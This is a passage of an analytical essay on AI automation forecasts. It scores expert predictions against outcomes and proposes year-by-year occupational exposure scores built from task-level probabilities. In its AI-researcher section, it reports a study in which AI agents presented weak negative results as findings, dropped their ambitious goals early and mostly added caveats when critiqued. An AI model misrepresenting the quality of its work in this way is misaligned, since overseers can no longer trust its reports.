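A platform could make that judgement more precise by modelling its question on one in the economists' survey. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that, at the end of 2030, the median member of an expert panel would agree that a single household robot on the market could do at least four of five chores as well as the median person. The chores were filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry from hamper to wardrobe, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. The robot had to succeed in more than 99% of attempts.

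A version for retail salespersons could list the 24 tasks from O*NET and set a success rate and a maximum cost. Forecasters would then predict the year in which a panel will agree that machines can do all the tasks. The answer would still depend on the panel, but forecasters would know exactly what it had to decide. A platform could pair this with a question about the number of retail salespersons. If that number stayed at four million, the panel's verdict would help to show whether machines still couldn't do the work or shops had chosen not to use them.

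## How the forecasts have fared so far

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected 20 of the 32 tasks in the survey to be feasible for machines within ten years. That period ended in the summer of 2026, so many of the forecast dates for tasks can now be compared with what machines have done, but far fewer of the dates for occupations have passed.

### An early score for the 2016 tasks

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked which of the survey's 32 tasks were feasible in February 2023, counting a task as feasible if an AI system had publicly done it. The median answers in the fixed-probabilities format implied that about 9 tasks would be feasible by then. Levermore judged that 10 were, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 because some of the judgements were subjective.

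The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Multiplying or dividing all the predicted waits by 1.5 raised the score to about 0.27, so the respondents had the overall pace about right.

The experts were less good at predicting which tasks would become feasible first. Someone who knew only that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be feasible, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, not much worse than the experts. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down. But Levermore also found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

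In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the 352 experts surveyed with predicting the AI revolution when nobody else did. They judged the pace well but predicted some events in the wrong order.

### Laundry before essays

The table compares five tasks with their even-odds dates. Grace and colleagues published the waits for the 2016 tasks, and the dates count those waits from mid-2016.

| Task | Survey | Even-odds date | Outcome |
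|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | Start of 2022 | Missed |
| Assemble any LEGO set with general-purpose robot hardware | 2016 | Autumn 2024 | Missed |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | Start of 2026 | About three years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | About 24 years early |
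| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | About 24 years early |

The 2016 respondents expected a robot to fold laundry four years before a program could write a good school essay. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its GPT-4 model had earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which American high-school students take and which includes essays. The best-known folding robot of the time, a two-armed machine described in *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022), was much slower than a person. It took just under two minutes on average to fold a crumpled garment and succeeded 93% of the time, whereas a shop employee can fold a T-shirt in a few seconds.

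DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, in which the best human score was 90.

Missed dates for games are harder to interpret. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would beat the best players of StarCraft II, a strategy game, by the middle of 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar had overtaken 99.8% of ranked players by 2019, and the company then moved on to other work. Because the survey asked what labs could do rather than what they would do, a missed game milestone may only mean that labs had lost interest. This explanation is less plausible for robots that handle cloth and small parts, which many companies would like to sell.

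The 2023 survey can't show which of the older tasks were already feasible. Grace and colleagues kept all of them on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done them. They also fitted curves that start at zero on the day of the survey, so even a task that AI could do years earlier received a date in the future.

### The open problem in mathematics

For the mathematics task in the 2023 survey, AI would receive a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and have to solve one "without more input from humans".

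On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

Whether this solution met the condition about human input depends on where the method came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea, and a strict judge would not count the result.

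However, the milestone requires only one solved problem, and a stronger case followed within a month. In October OpenAI posted manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *New Math from OpenAI*) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That is very close to the survey's set-up, in which the AI gets a list of problems and no further help. The milestone was probably met by October 2026, even if the September result doesn't count.

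Whether AI can already do a related task is still debatable. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2045 AI would routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". A model that works on problems chosen by people has not met the requirement to generate the theorems itself.

Grace and colleagues also noted that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could do either kind of mathematics. That gap is no longer possible, whether or not AI ever writes a bestseller.

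### Truck drivers

The 2016 forecast gave truck driving an even chance of being fully automatable by 2027, the earliest date for any of the four named occupations. Driverless freight is now a commercial service. In May 2025 the American company Aurora Innovation announced that its trucks had begun carrying customers' goods between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat, at first only by day and in good weather. Weeks later Aurora put an observer back in the seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, though the software still did the driving. Aurora opened a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, later that year.

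These routes cover the long motorway stretch between depots, which is the most predictable part of the job. The survey asked about feasibility, not adoption, so the small number of trucks is not evidence against the forecast. The choice of routes is better evidence, because a company whose trucks could handle any road, yard and delivery would have little reason to start with a few motorways in Texas.

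The accuracy of the 2027 forecast also depends on how much of the job respondents had in mind. The date looks nearly right for motorway driving alone, but the survey asked about the whole job, which machines cannot yet do.

A single 50% forecast can't be shown to be wrong, because its Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. The other median answers from 2016 are more useful for judging the forecast. Respondents gave truck driving a 10% chance of being automatable by 2021, when it clearly was not, and a 90% chance by 2036. If trucks still need drivers in 2037, the forecast will have done badly.

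### AI researchers

Respondents to the 2023 survey forecast a 50% chance that AI could produce a conference-quality machine learning paper by 2042. For the whole job of AI researcher, the forecast did not reach 50% until after 2053. Two experiments in 2026 tested how much of that work AI agents could do alone.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference.

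The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credit unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to the text. A second system, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly all of these failures on one of the questions.

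The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues describe both rejections as unambiguous, and the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance.

In the second experiment, the research group Epoch AI challenged models to invent a training technique instead of writing a paper (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The goal was to match a recent human technique that the models had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In a longer report with the same title, Owen (2026) concludes from the early evidence that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D.

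It is less clear whether AI has reached the survey's paper-writing milestone, because the survey asked only for a paper that "could be accepted". In 2025 a leading computational linguistics conference accepted a paper by Zochi, an AI system from the company Intology, although people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues consider such acceptances weak evidence. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. The randomness in reviewing makes acceptance a poor test of research ability, but it also makes the milestone easier to reach. AI may have reached the milestone more than fifteen years early on a lenient reading, but it has not done so on the reading most researchers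 would care about.

Neither experiment contradicts the forecast for the occupation, since hardly anyone in the 2023 survey expected machines to replace AI researchers by 2026. The experiments do show that machines can largely do the engineering but lag in choosing what to try and recognising a dead end.

These results may soon be out of date. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) more recently tested six models on everyday work at Epoch AI and found that none met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Tracking the occupation's individual tasks may be a better way to follow it.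 Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

### Radiologists

The best-known failed forecast in this field concerned radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

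Both periods are now over, and hospitals want more radiologists than before. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Steve Lohr (2025) reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told Lohr that his prediction had been too broad, that he had meant it to cover only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

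Rising employment doesn't by itself show that machines can't do the job. The evidence on image analysis is fairly favourable to Hinton. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without AI, and the false-alarm rate was no higher. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

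Earlier results from the trial showed that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. At that rate the same staff could read about 1.8 times as many scans, so a hospital could employ fewer radiologists or screen more women. The trial doesn't show that screening could be done without radiologists, because people still read the scans. Screening is also only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images.

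Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong because he treated reading images, the central task, as the whole occupation. His prediction about reading images was too early but may still come true.

### Forecasts for the next year or so

Forecasts over short periods are easier to score. In a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted how AI would advance during 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents had heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or social media. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the pace of progress.

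| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
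| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were good for two benchmarks, too low for two and too high for one. Forecasters were much further off on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and on public concern, which they overestimated threefold.

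The benchmark forecasts look slightly better than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Figures in Eli Lifland's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* imply that about two-thirds of participants answered after the announcement, so most participants had to predict a rise to about 41% from 24%, not from 2%.

Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have recently been too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved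 five, while the forecast for 2026 corresponded to about two.

They also underestimated the length of the software tasks AI could complete. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

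The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Reaching that from 1.5 hours would require the length to double about every two years. Recent progress has been much faster. METR's figures for 50% success, given in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), rose from 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours in early 2026, which is more than four doublings. The 2030 forecast for eight hours is probably too late.

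### From tasks to occupations

Recent advances in programming and mathematics have mostly come earlier than forecast, but the forecast dates for occupations aren't necessarily too late, because an occupation becomes fully automatable only when machines can do all of its tasks. Suppose a job has a digital task forecast to be automatable in 2040 and a physical task forecast for 2030. If the digital task becomes automatable 15 years early and the physical one 15 years late, the job's date moves from 2040 to 2045, even though the average error is zero.

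The adjustment should therefore differ between occupations. AI research involves almost no physical work, so its forecast date is the most likely to be too late, although the 2026 experiments suggest that the need for judgement may delay its automation. A retail salesperson has to arrange displays and wrap gifts, and the laundry and LEGO forecasts suggest that AI researchers have been too optimistic about that kind of work. This argument rests on only a handful of tasks, and nobody has yet been able to check it against a whole occupation.

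Accuracy over one year doesn't show whose long-range dates are right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected it later. Forecasters can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores matter for a job.

The 2016 forecasts for the four named occupations are not obviously wrong so far. The median answers imply chances of automatability by 2026 of about 50% for truck drivers, 33% for retail salespersons, 10% for surgeons and perhaps 2% for AI researchers. These chances add up to about one automatable occupation by now, and there are none. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of that result would have been 29%. It would have been higher if progress in one job tends to come with progress in others.

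| Forecast | Date | Can it be judged in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton on radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Yes. It was wrong about the occupation |
| Truck driver, 2016 survey | 2027 | Barely. The 90% date, 2036, is a better test |
| Retail salesperson, 2016 survey | 2031 | No |
| Truck driver, 2023 survey | About 2035 | No |
| Walsh's lists of jobs at risk | 2037 | No |
| Surgeon, both surveys | 2053 or later | No |
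| AI researcher, both surveys | After 2053 | No |
| All occupations, 2023 survey | 2116 | No |

For now, only early automation could count against the later dates. If machines could do all of an AI researcher's work in 2030, that would be strong evidence against a forecast that didn't reach a 50% chance until after 2053. If they still couldn't in 2050, the forecast would look better, but the true date could still be another century away.

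## Turning forecasts into measures of future exposure

Most exposure measures score what AI can do in an occupation at one moment. Someone choosing a career in 2026 would rather know what AI will be able to do there in 2036 or 2046. Dated forecasts could in principle provide this by giving an occupation a separate score for each year.

The most widely used exposure scores date from 2023, when Eloundou and colleagues rated O*NET tasks by whether access to a large language model would let a worker finish them in half the time with no loss of quality. Lund, Euyang and colleagues point out in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) that studies of policy still rely on these ratings, although the ratings describe the models of early 2023. Updated ratings would describe the present more accurately, but Lund and colleagues argue that they would still be "signals, not forecasts".

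### Frey and Osborne's undated probabilities

An older and better-known set of scores, from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), did measure future exposure. Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They read each occupation's O*NET description and asked whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do the work, given enough data. They counted an occupation as automatable only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and they labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

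To score the others, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings of things that machines were bad at. These covered dexterity and cramped workspaces, creativity, and social skills such as persuasion and caring for others. A statistical classifier learned how the 70 labels varied with the ratings. For any occupation, it could then combine the nine ratings into a single number, f, and turn that into a probability:

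P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives 50%, and an f of about 2.4 gives 92%, the score for retail salespersons. Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations this way. The study's famous result is that occupations with probabilities above 70% employed 47% of US workers. Another 19% worked in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% in occupations below 30%.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. The test shows that the researchers labelled occupations consistently, but it can't show that the labels were right.

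This procedure doesn't involve dates, so someone who expects shop work to be automatable by 2030 and someone who expects it by 2080 could both accept the figure of 92%. Frey and Osborne added a timescale afterwards, writing that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also suggested that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations being automated first. This timeline is hard to justify, because a score of 50% may only mean that an occupation's ratings resemble those of both groups.

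### Scoring tasks instead of occupations

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Using American answers to an international survey in which workers describe what they do, they estimated how the Frey–Osborne score of a person's occupation varied with that person's own tasks and traits such as education. They then used this relationship to predict a score for each worker. With the same 70% cut-off, only 9% of US jobs were at high risk. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, with national figures ranging from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

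Retail salespersons illustrate the difference. Frey and Osborne gave them a 92% chance of being automatable, but according to Arntz and colleagues, only 4% of them do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. For bookkeeping clerks, the figures were 98% and 24%.

The 9% estimate starts from Frey and Osborne's scores, so it is not an independent estimate of what machines can do. Part of the fall from 47% may also be a statistical effect, because a regression's predictions vary less than the scores it is fitted to, and so fewer of them exceed a high cut-off. If workers' tasks were unrelated to the scores, every worker would get the same middling prediction and nobody would be classed as high risk. The reply is therefore better evidence that the 47% depends on the method than that the true figure was 9%.

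*Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) broke the same occupation scores down into scores for individual tasks, on the grounds that workers can't do much with knowing that their job is 87% automatable. A companion website let people who did the jobs comment on the results. Any errors in the original labels also carried over to the task scores.

Duckworth, Graham and Osborne (2019), in *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence*, collected new judgements instead. They showed 156 experts the most important tasks from a sample of 70 occupations and asked whether existing technology could automate them. The experts gave 4,599 ratings on a scale from 1 (not automatable today) to 4 (completely automatable today). The researchers used a statistical model to extend the ratings to 2,067 "work activities" (O*NET's groups of similar tasks). They then scored each occupation by averaging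 the scores of its activities, weighted by importance. Preschool teachers scored 1.71 and air traffic controllers 2.93.

Duckworth and colleagues asked experts about the present so that nobody had to speculate about future technology. But their design would also suit forecasting well, because they could have shown the experts the same tasks and asked them to estimate when machines would be able to do each one.

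### A score for each year

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), for example, calculates an occupation's exposure from ratings of its tasks. Seven AI models rate each O*NET task. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system could halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require additional software or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the sum of its task scores, each multiplied by the task's share of working time.

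A dated version needs only one change, which is to replace each task's score with a probability that depends on the year:

E(t) = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(t)

Here wᵢ is the share of working time spent on task i, with all shares adding up to 1, and pᵢ(t) is the probability that machines will be able to do the task by year t. E(t) is the expected share of today's working time spent on tasks machines could do by year t. The formula is correct whether or not progress on different tasks is linked, which is a practical advantage over the probability that machines can do all of a job's tasks.

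Suppose a shop job consists of four tasks, and forecasters at the end of 2026 see a 50% chance that machines will be able to do them within 4, 8, 16 and 32 years, respectively. All the numbers are invented, and each task follows a gamma curve with the same shape as Dana's.

| Task | Share of time | Years to a 50% chance | By 2031 | By 2036 | By 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking payments and keeping records | 20% | 4 | 62% | 92% | 100% |
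| Advising customers | 40% | 8 | 28% | 62% | 92% |
| Arranging displays and shelves | 30% | 16 | 10% | 28% | 62% |
| Helping in the fitting room | 10% | 32 | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| Expected exposure | | | 27% | 53% | 78% |

The score for 2036 is 0.2 × 92% + 0.4 × 62% + 0.3 × 28% + 0.1 × 10%, or 53%. The chance that machines could do the whole job by then is at most 10%, the probability for the fitting room.

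If the four tasks had equal weights, the 2036 score would be 48%. The choice of weights can matter much more in real occupations. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), by Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, gives the example of massage therapists. The method of Eloundou and colleagues, which counts core tasks fully and supplemental tasks at half weight, rates 44% of a massage therapist's tasks as exposed, including keeping treatment records. But those tasks take up only about 16% of the therapist's time. Weighting by time also changed 11 of the occupations in the top 25 for exposure.

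O*NET records how often workers do each task, but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated these durations by asking a language model which task in each of many pairs takes longer, then finding durations that fit both the answers and the length of a working day. Weights based on these durations reflect the job as it is now. If machines take over the payments in the shop, the salesperson will spend more time on the other tasks, and the 2046 score will be based on an outdated mix of work.

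Dates could also help in scoring tasks for which AI would need software that nobody has built yet. Mouchel and colleagues found that their biggest difference from the 2023 ratings concerned these tasks. Giving them half a point is a convention, and no data can show whether it is the right amount of credit. Yet it determines whether the index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the older ratings do. In a dated score, forecasters would instead estimate when suitable software will exist, and those estimates can be right or wrong.

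A dated score would also differ slightly from existing indices, which mostly measure whether AI can speed up a worker. The forecasts estimate when a machine could do the task itself. Record-keeping might therefore score 1 on a present-day index but have only a 62% chance of being feasible for machines by 2031. Combining the two measures in one series would make exposure appear to fall when it had not.

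### The same job with the dates doubled

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, changing the question format doubled the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence. If the same change doubled the forecast waits for the shop job, they would become 8, 16, 32 and 64 years.

| Year | Exposure with the original dates | Exposure with the dates doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 27% | 11% |
| 2036 | 53% | 27% |
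| 2046 | 78% | 53% |

Each task now takes twice as long to reach any given probability, so the job doesn't reach its old 2036 score until 2046. Its score for 2036 falls by half, although neither the job nor anyone's knowledge of AI has changed. Switching to equal weights has a far smaller effect.

The format affects rankings of occupations less, but it can change them too. For example, one job might consist entirely of advising customers, while another is half payments and half fitting-room work. With the original dates, the adviser's job is more exposed in 2036, at 62% compared with 51% for the mixed job. With the dates doubled, the mixed job is more exposed, at 32% compared with 28%, because it contains a task that machines will probably learn early.

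Scores for the present are similarly unstable. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Yin and colleagues, who applied the 2023 rating instructions with three newer AI models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. A publisher of dated scores could at least show the uncertainty by calculating scores separately for each question format. For the shop job in 2036, the publisher would report a range of 27% to 53%.

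### Filling in the missing forecasts

The 2023 survey of AI researchers covered only four named occupations and 39 tasks, so an analyst would have to infer automation dates for nearly every occupation and task in O*NET from those few forecasts.

Frey and Osborne faced the same problem when they went from 70 occupations to 702. Duckworth and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of inference adds only a little information. Their best model came within half a point of the experts' combined rating 64.5% of the time, compared with 57.5% for guessing the average rating for every activity.

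The features that predict which tasks are hard for machines can also change. Frey and Osborne treated originality as an obstacle to automation, and thought occupations that require a lot of creativity were unlikely to be automated in the next few decades. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found that indices from before large language models do not correlate positively with a newer one. A model trained on the dates from the 2016 survey would have predicted that machines would fold laundry before they could write essays, and would have repeated that mistake across thousands of similar tasks.

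One remedy is to ask about many more tasks. If the 2023 survey had spread its task questions over O*NET's 2,067 work activities, each activity would have had about five forecasts. That is too few to estimate reliably when any one activity will be automatable, but the model would have had examples from every kind of work and would have had to extrapolate far less.

Analysts could also take the order of the tasks from an existing index and the dates from forecasters. Schaal scored about 19,000 tasks on features that should make them easier or harder for AI in the long run, such as how much training data exists and how far the work depends on knowledge that people can't put into words. The index has no dates, and Schaal prefers it to expert surveys partly because it doesn't require trusting predictions. If forecasters dated 50 tasks spread along Schaal's ranking, an analyst could estimate dates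 for the others from their positions between those 50. These estimates could be no more reliable than the ranking, but analysts would quickly see a problem if forecasters put the 50 tasks in a different order.

### From feasible to used

The formula for E(t) covers what machines could do. To estimate how much of the work employers will actually hand over, each term needs another factor:

U(t) = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ(t) × uᵢ(t)

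Here uᵢ(t) is the probability that employers use machines for task i by year t, if machines can do it.

Arnon makes a calculation of this kind for the whole US economy in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. Using ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, Arnon estimates that 40% of labor income is exposed to generative AI, but assumes that only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, which leaves about 9% of the economy. Arnon then spreads the effect over time with an adoption curve based on technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing, which 40% to 50% of workers were using at work by the end of each technology's first decade. Arnon projects that generative AI's boost to productivity growth will peak in the early 2030s and that it will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035.

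The dates on this path depend mostly on how fast AI is adopted. Arnon allows AI to become cheaper and more useful but keeps the ratings of what it can do at their 2023 values. Forecasts of when tasks will become feasible for AI would let the list of exposed tasks grow as well.

Applying the 23% to the shop job would reduce its 2036 score from 53% to 12%. Using the same percentage for every task is crude, since shops adopted self-checkout long before they could buy a robot to work in the fitting room. The adjustment also suits the AI researchers' forecasts for tasks better than their forecasts for occupations, because their definition of a fully automatable occupation already accounts for cost.

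### Keeping the dates current

Surveys of AI researchers are years apart, while forecasters on Metaculus can change their predictions every day. An analyst who has only an old survey can still make some corrections. Once machines can do a task, its probability becomes 100%. If they still can't do it by year s, the analyst can remove the years that have passed:

P(by t, given not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

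For example, the forecasters in the shop gave machines a 62% chance of being able to handle payments and records by 2031 and a 92% chance by 2036. If machines still can't do this work at the end of 2031, the probability for 2036 falls to (92 − 62) / (100 − 62), or 79%. This correction accounts for the date but not for other news. A platform could supply some of that news by running short-term questions on a few tasks in each group, which would show whether automation of the group was ahead of or behind the forecasts.

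Exposure scores go out of date, and several recent indices address this by measuring exposure again. Lund and colleagues describe one by Dominski and Lee (2025), who score occupations against five stages of AI, from narrow machine learning to agents. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that anyone can rerun it and compare two editions task by task. Repeated measurements show how exposure has changed, but readers have to project future exposure themselves.

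In a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, respondents estimated what share of tasks AI could feasibly do at the time, in five years and in ten. This came close to producing a dated score for the whole economy, but respondents gave a single percentage for each year without saying how sure they were, and they weren't asked to break it down by occupation. Metaculus has forecasts by occupation, which its hub displays beside published exposure rankings. Those forecasts are about employment, so they can't simply replace pᵢ(t) in the formula.

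### When the forecasts and the scores share a source

In April 2026, Metaculus described the occupations forecast to shrink by 17.2% by 2035 as the most AI-exposed, and those forecast to grow by 4.6% as the least exposed. This gap is not evidence that exposure scores predict job losses, because Metaculus chose both groups by their forecasts. A gap would appear even if the forecasters had not considered AI.

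Comparing the forecasts with published exposure rankings is a better test. Metaculus reports that they agree in most cases, but forecasters can see the rankings on the hub, and some probably knew them already. If they based their forecasts on the rankings, the agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The same doubt applies to the agreement between Walsh's readers and Frey and Osborne's labels. Disagreements, which on the hub include teachers and warehouse workers, are more useful. Metaculus suggests that forecasters considered things the scores leave out, such as classroom norms and how soon robots will arrive.

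Exposure measures also depend on one another. Mouchel and colleagues explain that Anthropic's measure of how people use its Claude models counts a task only if the 2023 ratings gave it at least 0.5, so it misses any use of Claude for tasks rated lower. Mouchel and colleagues used Anthropic's measure to weight the seven AI models in their index, and also released a version of the index without that step.

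This limits what researchers can gain by averaging. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven exposure measures, found that they disagreed markedly, and averaged five of them to give career advisers a more stable measure. Averaging reduces errors specific to each measure, but not errors they share. Two of the seven use data on Claude, and one of those two also relies on the 2023 ratings, which are another of the seven.

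Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping exposure scores out of a measure until it is finished. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) compares its classification of work with exposure scores only at the end. A forecasting platform could similarly hide the exposure rankings from a random half of its forecasters. If both halves' forecasts agreed with the rankings equally well, copying would be an unlikely explanation for the agreement.

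Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* reports that later changes in hiring and wages have partly validated several methods of predicting automation by software and robots. But hiring and wages may change as predicted for other reasons. Steele and Cruz cite research by Lambert and Schindler, who found a correlation of 0.7 between jobs that people can do remotely and jobs that generative AI can do. In their data, remote work explained the fall in entry-level employment better than AI did.

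### Extrapolating from measured success

Researchers can also estimate when future exposure will occur without asking anyone for a forecast, by measuring how well AI does tasks now and extending the trend. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this on the largest scale so far in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They wrote realistic examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks that involve text, had 41 language models attempt them, and collected more than 60,000 evaluations from people with experience of the work. The evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits.

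Mertens and colleagues then fitted a curve that relates success to the length of the task and the release date of the model:

log-odds of success = α + δR + β log₁₀T

R is the release date and T is the time a person would need for the task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 90% chance of success means odds of 9. In mid-2024 the best models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded on more than 70%. If progress continues at that pace, success rates for most of the tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030. For answers better than an average worker's, the range is 78% to 91%.

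The length of a task made little difference to the success rate. Making tasks ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, and models reached the same success rate on the longer tasks about nine months later. In METR's tests, which consist mainly of programming and research problems, success falls about four times as steeply with length. At that rate, with the same yearly progress, the delay would be about three years. An index that used length alone to predict when AI could do a task would therefore give quite different results depending on which study it used. Mertens and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the kinds of task, since much ordinary office work has no single correct answer.

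This method avoids the effects of question format and relies less on experts, who may be too optimistic about AI according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). It covers thousands of tasks, and its projections have been fairly stable so far. In a preliminary version from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues projected success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. One more year at the estimated pace would raise these to about 85% and 96%, close to what the larger July dataset implies for 2030.

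The study's main weakness is its choice of tasks. It includes only tasks that GPT-4 classified as ones where a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and every example came with all the information needed to complete it. Models answered 63% of the sales examples acceptably, but none of those examples required finding a missing delivery or calming an angry customer face to face. Mertens and colleagues also describe their projection as an upper bound, because computing power may not keep growing as fast as it has.

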